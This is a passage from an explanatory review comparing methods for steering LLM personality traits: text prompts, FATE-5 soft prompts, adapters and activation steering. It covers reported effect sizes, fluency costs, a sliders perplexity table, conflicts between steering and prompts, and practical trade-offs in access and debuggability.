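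*PERSONA* can also change the personality during a conversation. Before each reply, the model predicts a coefficient for every trait based on the situation. For instance, a model playing a food truck owner with a long queue might become less conscientious for one message. Judges preferred these replies to those of the unsteered model in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. The unsteered model is a weak baseline, since a text instruction to sound overwhelmed might have worked as well.

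Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, focused on which layers to add the direction to. They combined a layer that works well in general, with a weight of 0.8, and a layer that responds strongly to the current prompt, with a weight of 0.2. In Llama 3 8B, this produced an average difference of 2.64 points between high and low steering on a 1-to-5 scale. They compared this with 2.6 for prompts, 2.7 for fine-tuning and 2.9 for DPO, but those figures come from another study with a different scoring method. The replies stayed fairly fluent, partly because the team chose the largest steering strength (α) that kept average fluency at 3.5 out of 5 or higher. Accuracy on a test of scientific reasoning fell by up to six percentage points.

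The same study found that three dimensions accounted for 93% to 96% of the variation among the five trait directions in the four models for which it reports this figure. Keeping only those three dimensions helps remove noise, but some different settings of the five sliders would then push the model in exactly the same way.

The slider paper trains its directions in sequence, on internal activity that the earlier ones have shifted by random amounts, to limit the loss of fluency when several act at once. The test asked Llama 3 8B for high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is, so lower values usually mean more fluent writing:

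| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Directions trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Directions trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Training in sequence moved the traits much further and did far less damage, though perplexity still rose by 46%, just inside the 50% limit the researchers had set. They judged personality from questionnaire answers of fewer than 15 words, which leave little room for the text to become incoherent. The FATE-5 comparison asked for ten turns of conversation, and this difference probably explains part of the disagreement about fluency. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* doesn't have a text-prompt baseline.

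### Reading a trait without controlling it

Frising and Balcells report the least encouraging results for activation steering, using the largest model in this group (70 billion parameters). Their directions were good at detecting personality. They cleanly separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, even though the directions came from character descriptions rather than lists of adjectives.

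Steering with these directions was much less reliable. The researchers gave the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to choose the five that described it best. With the right kind of direction, raising the steering strength α moved the choices steadily from introverted to extraverted, though in uneven jumps. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength. In open-ended answers, the effect was small even without such a description.

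Frising and Balcells may have found a weak effect on longer answers because they added the direction only at the last token of the input, whereas the slider method adds it at every token the model generates. The effect of a single addition could fade as the reply gets longer, but it could still determine a choice that depends on the first few words.

The conflict with the prompt is a more serious concern, because real assistants nearly always have written instructions. If the text describes a cheerful guide and the steering pushes the model towards a reserved one, the model may follow the text. Before relying on steering, a developer would have to test it with the full prompt that customers will use.

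### Access, cost and readability

These are the practical differences between the routes:

| Route | Access needed | Work for each new model | Can people read the instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | Ordinary use | Testing the wording | Yes |
| Soft prompt | Input embeddings, and weights for training | Training an encoder | No |
| Adapter inside the layers | All weights | Training an adapter | No |
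| Activation steering | Internal activity while running | Finding and calibrating directions | No |

Many developers use closed models through online services that usually accept only text. They cannot use soft prompts, adapters or activation steering unless the provider builds in support for them.

The alternatives to text prompts need only modest hardware for a small open model. Cho and colleagues trained each encoder on one graphics processor, and the slider experiments ran on one Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card. The adapters differ greatly in size. PsychAdapter adds 393,216 parameters to Llama 3 8B, while the last layer of FATE-5's encoder has about 134 million if it connects all 512 units to all 262,144 outputs. After setting up any of these methods, the developer can use a new trait vector without more training, but must start again for a new base model. A text template can be moved to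 another model in seconds, though its recovery error may change.

Text prompts and soft prompts also take up part of the model's context window. A soft prompt from FATE-5 uses 64 positions, however complex the personality is, while activation steering uses none.

Readable prompts are easier to debug. Suppose an assistant with an agreeableness of 70 starts insulting customers. With a text prompt, an engineer can look for the phrase that may be responsible and delete it. With FATE-5, the engineer can check that the requested agreeableness was 70, but the trait values are then converted into 262,144 numbers, which contain no phrase to delete. The engineer would have to change the trait values by trial and error or retrain the encoder.

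On present evidence, FATE-5 is the most precise method for a small open model, at least when measured by questionnaire. A well-written text prompt is the better starting point when natural conversation matters more than hitting an exact value. Activation steering has strong effects and its strength can be adjusted instantly, but the developer has to check that long conversations stay fluent. The methods can also be combined, for example by describing the character in text and making small corrections with a steering direction. Frising and Balcells's results suggest that such corrections might do nothing. When their prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no effect whether it agreed with the description or opposed it, although the model was already choosing extraverted statements and so had little room to become more extraverted.
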